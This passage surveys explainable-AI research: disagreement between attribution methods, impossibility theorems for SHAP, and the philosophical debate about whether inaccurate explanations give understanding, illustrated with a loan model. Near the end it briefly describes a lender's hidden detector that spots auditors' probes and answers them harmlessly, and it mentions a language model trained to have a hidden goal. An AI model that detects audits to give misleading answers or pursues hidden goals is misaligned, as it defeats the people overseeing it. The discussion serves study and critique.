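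They then compared six methods on four datasets. For news articles, they listed the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared at the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

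Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they answer different questions. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient is larger for history than for income, while integrated gradients from a baseline with neither feature assigns no credit to history. But practitioners do not seem to choose a method by the question it answers. When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolved such conflicts, in 86% of the answers they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

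*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them. People would then not have to choose which explanation to trust, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

Explanations from the same method can also change when a bank merely retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examined 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of them. In lending data, for example, income is strongly correlated with the debt-to-income ratio. If a bank retrains its model 20 times with different random seeds, income may rank as the most important feature about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

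They proved that this is unavoidable for correlated features. Suppose two equally good models rely on the same two features in opposite orders. A ranking that orders the features faithfully for each model must differ between the models, so the only way to keep it stable without misrepresenting either model is to leave the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable, which reduces reversals to below 1%.

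This is useful to a bank that wants to know which features matter in its data, but less useful to the applicant, because only one of those models refused the loan. SHAP may describe that model correctly even if another of the models would have been different.

### What feature scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a positive feature score can be a very unreliable sign that more of the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way.

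Contributions that add up correctly may not show how a change in the input would affect the score. Suppose a model scores applicants only on their years of credit history, giving 0.2 for none and 0.5 for five years. Any method whose contributions add up to the difference must assign +0.3 to those five years, whether the score rises steadily with each year or climbs to 0.7 after three years and then falls. But a sixth year would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

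The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Complete* means that the contributions add up, as local accuracy requires. *Linear* means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near a case, such as rising with income. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is not, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

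$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would do equally well.

The proof requires a model flexible enough to behave differently near the case than further from it, which neural networks usually are and linear models are not. The proof also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the models people train are this misleading.

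Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the explanations had predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

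Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness scores for refused borrowers take this approach. It can require many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, detecting a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

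Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other cases. Without some limit on the model's complexity, gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals all fail this standard. For example, a counterfactual can correctly state what the model would predict if one applicant's details were changed, without narrowing down its predictions for anyone else.

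The same methods become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for example that it is a shallow decision tree or that its score changes only gradually. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by also publishing such a limit on the model's complexity, as long as the limit is true.

### Must a simpler explanation be false?

Rudin thinks people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. She argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, it would *be* the model, and people could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases.

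This works against surrogates, which make a prediction for every input and can get some wrong, as the LIME fit did when it predicted approval for the refused loan applicant. It does not work against partial explanations. For example, "The bank refuses everyone with a short credit history" leaves out the scores, the threshold and the role of income, but it is true of all four rows of the loan table.

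Létoffé and colleagues study explanations of this kind, which name a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision. The loan example shows that an explanation can leave things out and still be exactly correct, although Mattioli and colleagues write that an explanation people can understand must leave things out and so be "only approximately correct".

Rudin also argues that an explanation can be true and still omit so much that it is useless, as with the husky and the flute. This argument is harder to answer. Günther and colleagues' results support it by showing that people may learn nothing about a complex model's other decisions, even from a correct explanation.

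Rudin also worries that people will make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). An explanation of the score would not reveal an error such as a wrong age.

Even Rudin accepts that explanations can help find faults. One network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin thinks a post-hoc explanation would have made this visible. Developers can check such a clue by testing the model, so they don't need every explanation to be reliable, but a refused applicant usually can't test the model.

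### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and offers a three-rule alternative to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

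That is good evidence that courts do not need 130 factors. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes the model would be interpretable if its owner published it.

The general claim is about structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning). In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped the team correct problems in the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

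Credit records are also structured data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which interpretable models often lost little or no accuracy. One well-known type, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for each feature and can include terms for pairs of features. The loan formula has this form, so such a model could reproduce it exactly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls this type state of the art for tables, based on comparisons with random forests and other standard methods.

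But opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models learn in advance from large collections of tables, many of them synthetic. Such a model scores a new applicant by taking the bank's past cases and the new one as input, without adjusting any parameters. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan-default data. Two recent foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest where the data were scarce or defaults were rare.

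*TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap across 49 datasets, with average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular kind of boosted tree.

Boosted trees are opaque too, so these figures do not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. But if interpretable models still roughly match boosted trees, they are now a few percentage points less accurate than the best opaque models. A gap of two points would mean 200 more errors in 10,000 decisions. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability would then no longer be a myth, though it might be acceptable in exchange for rules that a defendant can read and dispute.

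The claim is weakest for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but argues that designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture matters, and its heatmaps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. The heatmaps don't show what the network recognised in each patch, though. Rudin's evidence comes from tables, whose columns have fixed meanings. A chatbot takes free text, which has no such columns, so that evidence gives little reason to expect an equally capable chatbot that people could read like the three rules.

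## Can an inaccurate explanation still give understanding?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez agrees with Rudin that surrogate models are always false to some degree. Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Páez instead wants researchers to give up on explanation in the strict sense and aim for understanding, which a false model can sometimes provide.

### From explanation to understanding

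Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be *factive*, which means that every statement in it must be true. Without this requirement, phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would still explain why wood burns. In *The Pragmatic Turn*, Páez accepts the requirement and builds an argument on it:

1. A scientific explanation has to be true, so the person who gives it needs access to the causes or laws behind the outcome.
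2. Nobody has that access to an opaque model. Its training involves chance, and its calculations involve millions of interdependent values. Even someone who examined the data and all the weights could not trace a success or failure to a particular causal path through the network.
3. Nobody can therefore explain, in the scientific sense, why an opaque model made a particular decision.
4. People can gain understanding from representations that are partly false.
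5. XAI should therefore aim at understanding.

Páez accepts that someone could give a true account of a network's general design and purpose, but that account would not explain why the network rejected a particular applicant.

A second argument for focusing on understanding would hold even if true explanations turned out to be available. Science students are expected to work up to the best explanations in their field. Nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist, so what they can understand has to guide the choice of explanation.

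### Subway maps and models that are "true enough"

The claim that people can learn from false representations comes from scientific practice. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the network easier to follow. The map still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. A clockwork model of the solar system can also show why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, perhaps better than a written explanation can. Someone might understand the motion from the model without being able to explain it in words.

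The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whom Páez quotes, argues that an inaccurate model can be "true enough" because it is approximately true, departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or is false only for cases nobody cares about.

The loan model offers an example of the last kind. Suppose a bank clerk deals only with high-income applicants and uses the rule "start at 0.5 and add 0.4 for a long history". The rule is wrong for low-income applicants, for whom a long history adds only 0.1, but the clerk never meets them. A manager who wanted to know how the bank treats poorer customers could not use this rule.

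Páez calls a surrogate an "interpretative model" and sets three conditions for a good one. It must match the black box closely enough, its users must know where it stops being reliable, and they must be able to understand it. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that XAI produces things that resemble scientific models, not the explanations people give one another in everyday life. Páez thinks the resemblance is an advantage because scientists learn from such models.

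The second condition is easy to neglect. Passengers know that a subway map is not drawn to scale, but an applicant who is refused and given a list of weights may not know that they come from a straight-line approximation of the model.

### Understanding a decision, a system and a purpose

Philosophers distinguish between *understanding why* something happened and *objectual understanding*, which is a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on one another. Páez argues that the two cannot be separated neatly enough to say that a refused applicant needs only the first and a developer needs the second.

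Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding why something happened is a small-scale form of objectual understanding, which is the understanding of a subject or system, so understanding one decision requires some grasp of the model that made it. For example, someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but has never thought about how, knows why the planet is warming. They still cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering those questions would require some grasp of how the atmosphere works.

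This seems right for the loan. An applicant told only "your history is too short" knows a reason for the refusal, but to understand the refusal they would also need to know something about how history and income combine, for example that a long history would not have been enough with a low income.

Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened requires a true account of its cause, even if the standard for objectual understanding is looser. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who believes vandals burned down their house when the real cause was faulty wiring. This person does not understand why the house burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

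The bridge example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Páez draws from it. Newton's theory is wrong about things that make no noticeable difference to a bridge. If the engineer blamed the wrong girder, we would say they did not understand the collapse, just as we say of the owner who blames vandals. Some philosophers, whom Páez calls moderate factivists, hold that only the central claims have to be true. Their position fits both examples. It would also rule out an explanation that wrongly blamed the applicant's income for the refusal, however well it worked in other ways.

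*Functional understanding* means knowing what something is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, which is a fact about its mechanism, and because its owner set it for that time, which is a fact about its function. Psychologists have found that people often prefer functional reasoning and seem to find it less demanding. Someone can have a functional understanding of a credit model without knowing anything about its internal calculations.

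### Why Páez finds input-output methods insufficient

Many post-hoc methods change a model's inputs and record how the outputs respond. Páez thinks these methods can provide only functional understanding, and that a researcher who settles for this has partly given up on explaining why a model behaves as it does.

Data change after training, so a pattern that held for past borrowers may not hold for future ones. A model's record of accurate predictions cannot show which patterns will last. Páez argues that people need some objectual understanding of a model to be confident that it has learned the right patterns.

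LIME, an input-output method, revealed one of the best-known examples of a fragile pattern. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in its own set of photographs. LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background, which was common in the wolf pictures. People could tell without looking inside the model that it would fail on wolves with no snow around them, but only because they knew that snow is not part of a wolf. Information about the network's mechanism would not have replaced that knowledge.

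Páez also worries that designers will tailor functional explanations to what users want and expect, which makes oversimplification and bias more likely. This is a real danger, but it applies equally to surrogate models, whose designers also have to decide what to leave out.

The last objection is that nobody can settle who was at fault for a model's unexpected and harmful decision if they know only how accurate the model has been in the past. That is true, but input-output methods reveal more than past accuracy. For instance, they can show that a model depends on gender, which may be enough to hold a lender responsible. They are less useful for finding out whether the fault came from the data, the training or a later change to the software.

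It is also unclear where LIME belongs in this scheme. LIME is a linear approximation, and Páez lists linear approximations among the most widely used interpretative models, which are supposed to provide objectual understanding. But a few pages later, LIME appears as a technique for functional explanations. LIME learns only from inputs and outputs, but so does a decision tree that imitates a network's answers, so if leaving the black box closed is a fault, both have it.

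Páez's account of experimenting with a system contains a similar tension. Páez first describes adjusting an input and watching the effect as a way of beginning to understand how something works, but later says that this is not "genuine counterfactual reasoning" when users do it to a machine-learning model, because they are generalising from a few cases without any theory of the model.

*Axe the X in XAI* partly removes the inconsistency. In it, Páez classes LIME as a local method and recommends global surrogates, such as short decision trees, because they show how features combine. That is a sensible reason to prefer a tree to a list of weights, but a person can understand the tree without understanding the network. The surrogate that approved homeowners matched all the bank's decisions, but someone who studied it carefully would have learned nothing about the role of income or credit history.

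### Can a model be too complex to explain?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that opaque models can be explained. They hold that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation.

The clearest case uses a theory that the philosopher Carl Hempel developed with Paul Oppenheim in the 1940s. On this theory, people explain an event by deducing it from at least one law and some particular facts. For example, a steel ball on a table moves because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could add the distance to the magnet, the friction of the table and the laws of motion. This would make the explanation harder to follow, but the physicist would still be deducing the movement from laws and facts.

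The refused loan has the same form. The formula and the bank's threshold serve as the laws, and the applicant's high income (*i* = 1) and short history (*h* = 0) are the facts. Together they give

$$f(1,0) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 < 0.55$$

and so the bank refuses.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a real 18-layer network that assesses breast tissue density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a clinic its classifications matched those of experts 90% of the time across four categories of density. To explain one of these classifications, someone would deduce it from a list of every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category.

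Erasmus and colleagues accept that hardly anyone would learn much from such a list. They think that complexity stops people from understanding an explanation but doesn't stop it from being one. They use *interpretation* to mean turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand.

An interpretation need not be false. In one example, a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so −3 and 3 both give 3. Someone who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler explanation that the network returns whatever it receives. That explanation is exactly true for positive numbers, just as the clerk's rule is for high-income applicants. LIME also restricts the range of cases, but it approximates as well, so it can be wrong even about the case it is supposed to explain.

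The two sides disagree about whether explanation must come before understanding. Erasmus and colleagues hold that people can explain something without understanding it, but must be able to explain it in order to understand it. Páez holds that people can understand a model that nobody can explain. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", since both sides agree that a doctor needs something simpler than a list of weights. But it also has a practical side, because if a complete and true account of the model exists, a developer can check simplified accounts against it.

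### The reply that this is trivial or false

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez calls the claim that every network can be explained "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows about it, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account.

Erasmus and colleagues write that they are concerned with the accounts scientists give, and that calls for explainable AI are not calls for explanations that exist whether or not anyone can state them. The question is therefore whether someone can write down a true account of a network's decision. Páez gives several reasons to think nobody can.

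One objection is that nobody can make sense of how a network's weights relate to its input features, because each input passes through many nonlinear steps. The account would probably be hard to understand for this reason, as Erasmus and colleagues concede, but that does not make it false.

Hempel also required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights is a collection of particular facts about one model. Páez writes that there is "nothing general in a trained ML model". Earlier in the same chapter, however, Páez calls a trained model "akin to a law of nature" because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The earlier description seems better because the loan formula, though not a law of nature, determines the score of every applicant the bank will ever see.

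The objections to the other theories of explanation are stronger. Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's statistical theory to explain why the mammogram network is usually accurate. Páez points out that this doesn't answer a patient's question, which is about one result. They also explain the network using theories of physical causation, in which causes transmit energy or physical structure. Páez thinks this is only an analogy, because artificial neurons pass numbers to one another.

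### Are true explanations really out of reach?

Páez's original argument relied partly on the randomness of training, but random training does not make the finished network's calculations random. Nobody can predict the order of a shuffled pack of cards, but anyone can turn the cards over afterwards and read it. *Axe the X in XAI* itself says, in a discussion of statistical explanation, that "the trained model does not behave stochastically". Chatbots usually choose each token by a random draw, but the network first calculates the probabilities for that draw, and a developer can record which token was chosen.

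Páez also claims that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings of the weights would give the same predictions. In the loan network, for example, swapping the two internal units, *u* and *v*, along with all their connections would leave every score the same, so nobody could tell from the scores which version the bank was using. But the bank could find out by looking in the model file. The argument shows that people cannot work out the weights from a model's behaviour, which is a serious obstacle for a refused applicant or an outside auditor, but it gives no reason to think that the developer cannot know them.

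A true account of the network's calculation therefore exists, and some people have access to it, but they may still lack one short enough to follow. In 2019, Páez thought that nobody could trace a decision to particular causal paths in the hidden layers. Bau and colleagues' experiment with tree units had made this doubtful a year earlier. Lindsey and colleagues added to the doubt when they replaced a language model's Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento".

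Whether these results count as causal explanations depends on what a cause is. The philosopher James Woodward holds that X causes Y if changing X, without changing anything else that could affect Y, changes Y across a range of circumstances. The Texas experiment fits this account well. Páez suggests that Erasmus and colleagues should have used a theory like Woodward's, since it does not require a network to contain physical mechanisms. They had decided against it because Woodward expects an explanation to be "deeper or more satisfying" than its rivals, and they did not want such preferences to decide whether something is explainable.

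Mechanistic interpretability provides some of the causal truths that Páez thought unavailable, but its findings still need to be simplified. For example, researchers can truthfully report that replacing these features changed the answer to Sacramento. It is more useful to say that the model first works out the state and then its capital, but that statement relies on labels people chose and leaves out the shortcut the model used at the same time.

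A readable explanation of a large model, whether from LIME or an attribution graph, is still likely to be partly false or incomplete. Páez's practical advice is easier to defend than the claim that true explanations are impossible in principle.

### When a falsehood helps

Some critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they leave people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it as an argument. A method such as LIME computes a different function from the original model and doesn't match its outputs perfectly. Anything with both faults probably gives little understanding, so LIME probably gives little.

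Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because respected scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* units of gas, using a constant *R*:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. This is false, and a more complicated equation that allows for both effects is more accurate. But the effects barely matter at low pressure and high temperature, and leaving them out of the law makes that clear.

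A more extreme example is a model of food sharing in vampire bats, which need to feed every night and sometimes regurgitate blood for a neighbour that has found none. Biologists model this as a repeated game between two players, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No bat population is like that, but the model still helps to explain how sharing can evolve: bats that return favours do better in the long run.

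In science, deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealisations. According to Fleisher, they help by making a model simple enough to use, showing which factors make no difference, and directing attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME seems to do the same when it greys out the parts of a photograph that had little effect on the classification.

This comparison answers the objection as stated by showing that a false model *can* give understanding, but it does not show that any particular LIME explanation does. The gas law leaves out something that barely matters, while a linear surrogate of the loan model leaves out the interaction between income and history, which matters a great deal to the refused applicant. LIME can produce a good idealisation or a misleading one, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses, and the applicant never sees that choice.

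Physicists also know roughly when the gas law breaks down. Fleisher notes that LIME warns its user if it cannot find a reasonably faithful model. But in the loan example, a surrogate could fit closely and still rank the features wrongly.

### How to tell an idealisation from a deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, thinks that Fleisher shows what these methods aim at but not whether they succeed. A convenient falsehood can mislead, as it did when the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and RIVM later removed the assumption.

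Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. The gas law passes and the nitrogen model fails. Sullivan then suggests ways to turn the standard into tests for XAI. The *map* test asks whether the explanation model *e* gives the same output as the black box *b* for every input *x*:

$$\forall x \;\; b(x) = e(x)$$

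The *elimination* test applies to one decision at a time. Let *X* be the full set of input features and *I*ₑ the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant. Removing any group *Y* of those irrelevant features should leave the decision unchanged:

$$\forall Y \subset I_e \;\; b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

In the loan model, the surrogate with equal weights fails the map test because it agrees with the bank about only three of the four kinds of applicant. The explanation "your credit history is too short" treats income as irrelevant to the refusal, and it passes the elimination test because the bank refuses everyone with a short history, whatever their income. Baseline Shapley, with neither feature present in the baseline, gives history a score of 0. If the applicant takes this to mean that history was irrelevant, the explanation fails the elimination test, because the bank would have approved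 them if their history had been long.

The map test is not enough on its own, because the homeowner surrogate would pass it. The elimination test comes closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but someone has to decide what "removing" a feature means and repeat the test for each decision.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP generally fall short. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Slack and colleagues hid their models' reliance on race from both methods, which suggests that the methods do not reliably identify what makes a difference to a decision. This evidence is limited because they built the models to deceive. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test directly. The explanations that Létoffé and colleagues study would pass it by definition, because each gives a set of features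 whose values guarantee the decision.

A weaker version of either test requires its condition to hold only with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks this could be good enough for a developer looking for bugs. A refused applicant, however, usually wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

Whether a distortion matters also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to present, even if counterfactuals cannot be false because they come from the model itself, as their supporters sometimes argue. An explanation meant to help people understand the model can ignore that a pay rise also increases a person's savings, at least when the model ignores it too. But leaving this out makes advice to the applicant worse, as Karimi and colleagues' example of the salary and bank balance showed.

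Good advice can also hide the real reason for a decision. If race was the most important factor in a lender's decision to refuse a loan, the advice would leave it out, because the applicant cannot change their race, and would mention something like existing debt instead. Sullivan considers this acceptable only if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision. Even then, an applicant who received only the advice would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

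Whether an inaccurate explanation gives understanding also depends on its audience. People who use the ideal gas law generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate, but many people who receive an explanation of an AI decision know very little about machine learning. An idealisation that helps a data scientist understand a model may therefore mislead a customer.

One possible remedy is using several imperfect explanations together. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Sullivan suggests combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals in the same way, which would also make it harder to manipulate all of them at once. But someone would have to decide what to do when the explanations conflict, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues questioned had no principled way to do so. Several explanations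 can also overwhelm an ordinary user, so Sullivan thinks this approach may be useful only to people who audit models.

### Is a short explanation enough to judge a decision?

Many people want an explanation so they can judge whether a decision was justified. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* argues that an explanation can often serve this purpose if it is brief and allows accurate predictions, even if it does not describe how the model works.

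Zerilli thinks that when a machine does a person's job, we should normally accept the kind of explanation we would accept from a person. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not see scans of the members' brains. The council might explain, for example, that it wanted to protect a park and believed tall buildings would spoil it.

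People can give such an account of a machine by treating it *as if* it had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. The wolf classifier behaves as if it believed that snow indicates a wolf. Though very short, this explanation is enough to show that the classifier's answers are unjustified.

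A complete description, by contrast, may not help anyone judge a network's decision. Zerilli points out that every neural network is a "mathematical glass box", because each step of its calculation is precisely defined. Erasmus and colleagues mean something similar when they call networks explainable, but Zerilli thinks so much detail would obscure the reasons a person needs.

Requiring explanations to predict behavior is supposed to rule out those that merely sound good. If a stated reason really influenced what the system did, an observer should be able to use it to predict what the system will do in other cases. Mayne and colleagues tested chatbots' explanations in much this way, with another model as the observer. The explanations improved its predictions, but it still made many mistakes.

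However, an explanation can predict a model's outputs without identifying the reason for them. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well, although the model never uses race. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reveals a real pattern in the outcomes. It would help someone studying racial disparities, but it would mislead a defendant who wanted to know which entry in their record to dispute.

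Zerilli also assumes that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so that people can take their apparent reasons at face value. This is reasonable for the risk-scoring networks in the paper's examples, but less so for current language models, since researchers have trained at least one to have a hidden goal.

Zerilli thinks a deeper explanation is sometimes necessary. Engineers need one to repair or improve a system, and anyone needs one if the short explanation does not predict well. The hardest case is a decision based on a strange correlation nobody can explain. A reviewer might know exactly which features the model used and still be unable to tell whether the decision was justified, because the missing knowledge is about the world and not about the model.

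## Who needs which explanation?

A bank teller, a refused applicant and a software engineer may want different things from an explanation of the same loan model. Zednik builds on this difference a theory in which an explanation succeeds if it gives its recipients the knowledge they need for their role in dealing with the system.

### Six roles around one loan

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes six roles that people can have around a machine-learning system. Zednik applies these roles to a loan model that outputs a risk score, so a high score counts against the applicant.

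| Role | Who has it in the loan case | What can go wrong without the right knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the applicant's details and receives the score | The teller types the date of birth in the wrong format and gets a meaningless score |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides on the loan | The employee does not realise that 0.794 means a high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | The applicant cannot find out which factors led to the refusal |
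| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | They cannot find out which of their data the bank holds |
| Creator | The engineers and administrators who build and maintain the system | They cannot correct the model's behaviour efficiently |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer who investigates the system | The examiner cannot tell whether the model treats a foreign birthplace as a risk |

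One person can have several roles. Someone who uses a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment. In their version of the loan case, the executors are the senior staff who set the lending rules, because the staff at the counter only pass on the result. By that standard, the executor for the four-score model is whoever set the threshold at 0.55.

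People in different roles also want conflicting things. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, and the lender worries that applicants who know this will game the system. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could plan for such conflicts by giving each role different kinds of explanation. This is practical, but it lets the lender decide how much a refused applicant may learn.

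### Four questions from the study of vision

To work out what each role requires, Zednik borrows three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982 for explaining how brains process information. The computational level covers *what* a system does and *why* that is appropriate, the algorithmic level covers *how* the system does it, and the implementational level covers *where* in the physical machinery it happens.

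One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register, which adds up prices. Addition is appropriate because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the total should not depend on the order the goods are scanned in. The register might add the digits from right to left and carry, and it might do this with a chip or metal gears.

The same questions apply to the four-score loan model, treated as the small network with an internal unit *u*:

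| Question | Answer for the refused applicant | Who mainly needs it | Methods that may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | It returns 0.5 for a high income and a short history | Operators | Heatmaps, LIME |
| Why is that appropriate? | About half of past borrowers like this repaid | Executors, examiners, decision-subjects, data-subjects | Heatmaps and LIME, if people recognise the features they pick out |
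| How does the model do it? | Unit *u*, which responds only to both features together, stays at 0 | Creators | Feature detectors, probes |
| Where does this happen? | In a particular chip in a particular data centre | Creators, occasionally others | Feature detectors, on some specialised hardware |

A heatmap helps an operator find mistakes. If a risk score looks far too high, the most likely cause is an error in one of the inputs that the map marks as important, such as the date of birth. A misspelled surname probably made no difference. Creators can use the same map to decide which inputs the model doesn't need, and hackers can use it to find small changes that will produce a wrong output.

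Creators mostly need to know how a model works, but they rarely need to know its individual weights. Zednik imagines a loan network that has learned to combine its inputs into abstract categories, one of which roughly corresponds to "foolhardy". The network might put a past victim of a Ponzi scheme in this category, although a bank employee would see nothing unusual in the application. An engineer who wanted to change how the model treats such people would first have to find the category.

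Data subjects and examiners may care where a computation happens, because the country in which a company stores personal data affects which laws protect it. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover what a self-driving car was processing from hardware that no longer works.

Roles and questions match less closely than the table suggests. Zednik first says that examiners mainly ask why, but in the paper's conclusion he groups them with creators as people who ask how. The conclusion describes some examiners better. For example, Slack and colleagues' dishonest lender used a hidden detector to spot an auditor's altered cases and give harmless answers to them. An examiner who could look inside the system would have a good chance of finding the detector.

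### Why many people should look outward

Zednik argues that people in most of the roles (executors, examiners, applicants and earlier borrowers) should be "looking out" at the environment where the model learned and where people use it, rather than opening the black box.

The argument depends on what a why-question asks. Let *f* be the function that the model computes from its inputs to its outputs, and let *f′* be the corresponding regularity in the world. To say what the loan model does, one describes *f*:

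$$f(1,0) = 0.5$$

To say why, one has to show that *f* tracks *f′*. If the score is meant to estimate the chance of repayment, *f′*(1, 0) is the share of people with a high income and a short history who repay their loans. If that share is about half, the score is appropriate.

A model may be used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Suppose half of the bank's past borrowers of this kind repaid, but its new ones are mostly young doctors, and 80% of them repay. The model still returns 0.5, and its internal workings haven't changed. To see that the score is now too low, someone would have to compare it with how many current borrowers repay.

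Zednik illustrates the point with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network classified the photographs correctly by recognising the weather rather than the tanks.

A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds. This would have mattered to the commander deciding whether to shoot, to a court investigating the decision afterwards, and to the crews inside the tanks. None of them would need to know about the network's layers. A real classifier had the same fault, telling wolves from huskies by the snow.

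It is riskier to conclude from a heatmap that a system can be trusted than that it can't. Zednik suggests that such maps could reassure tank crews if they showed that the system was trustworthy, but a map that highlighted the tank would be weak evidence of this. Rudin shows two heatmaps of a husky, one for the right answer and one for "transverse flute", that look much the same.

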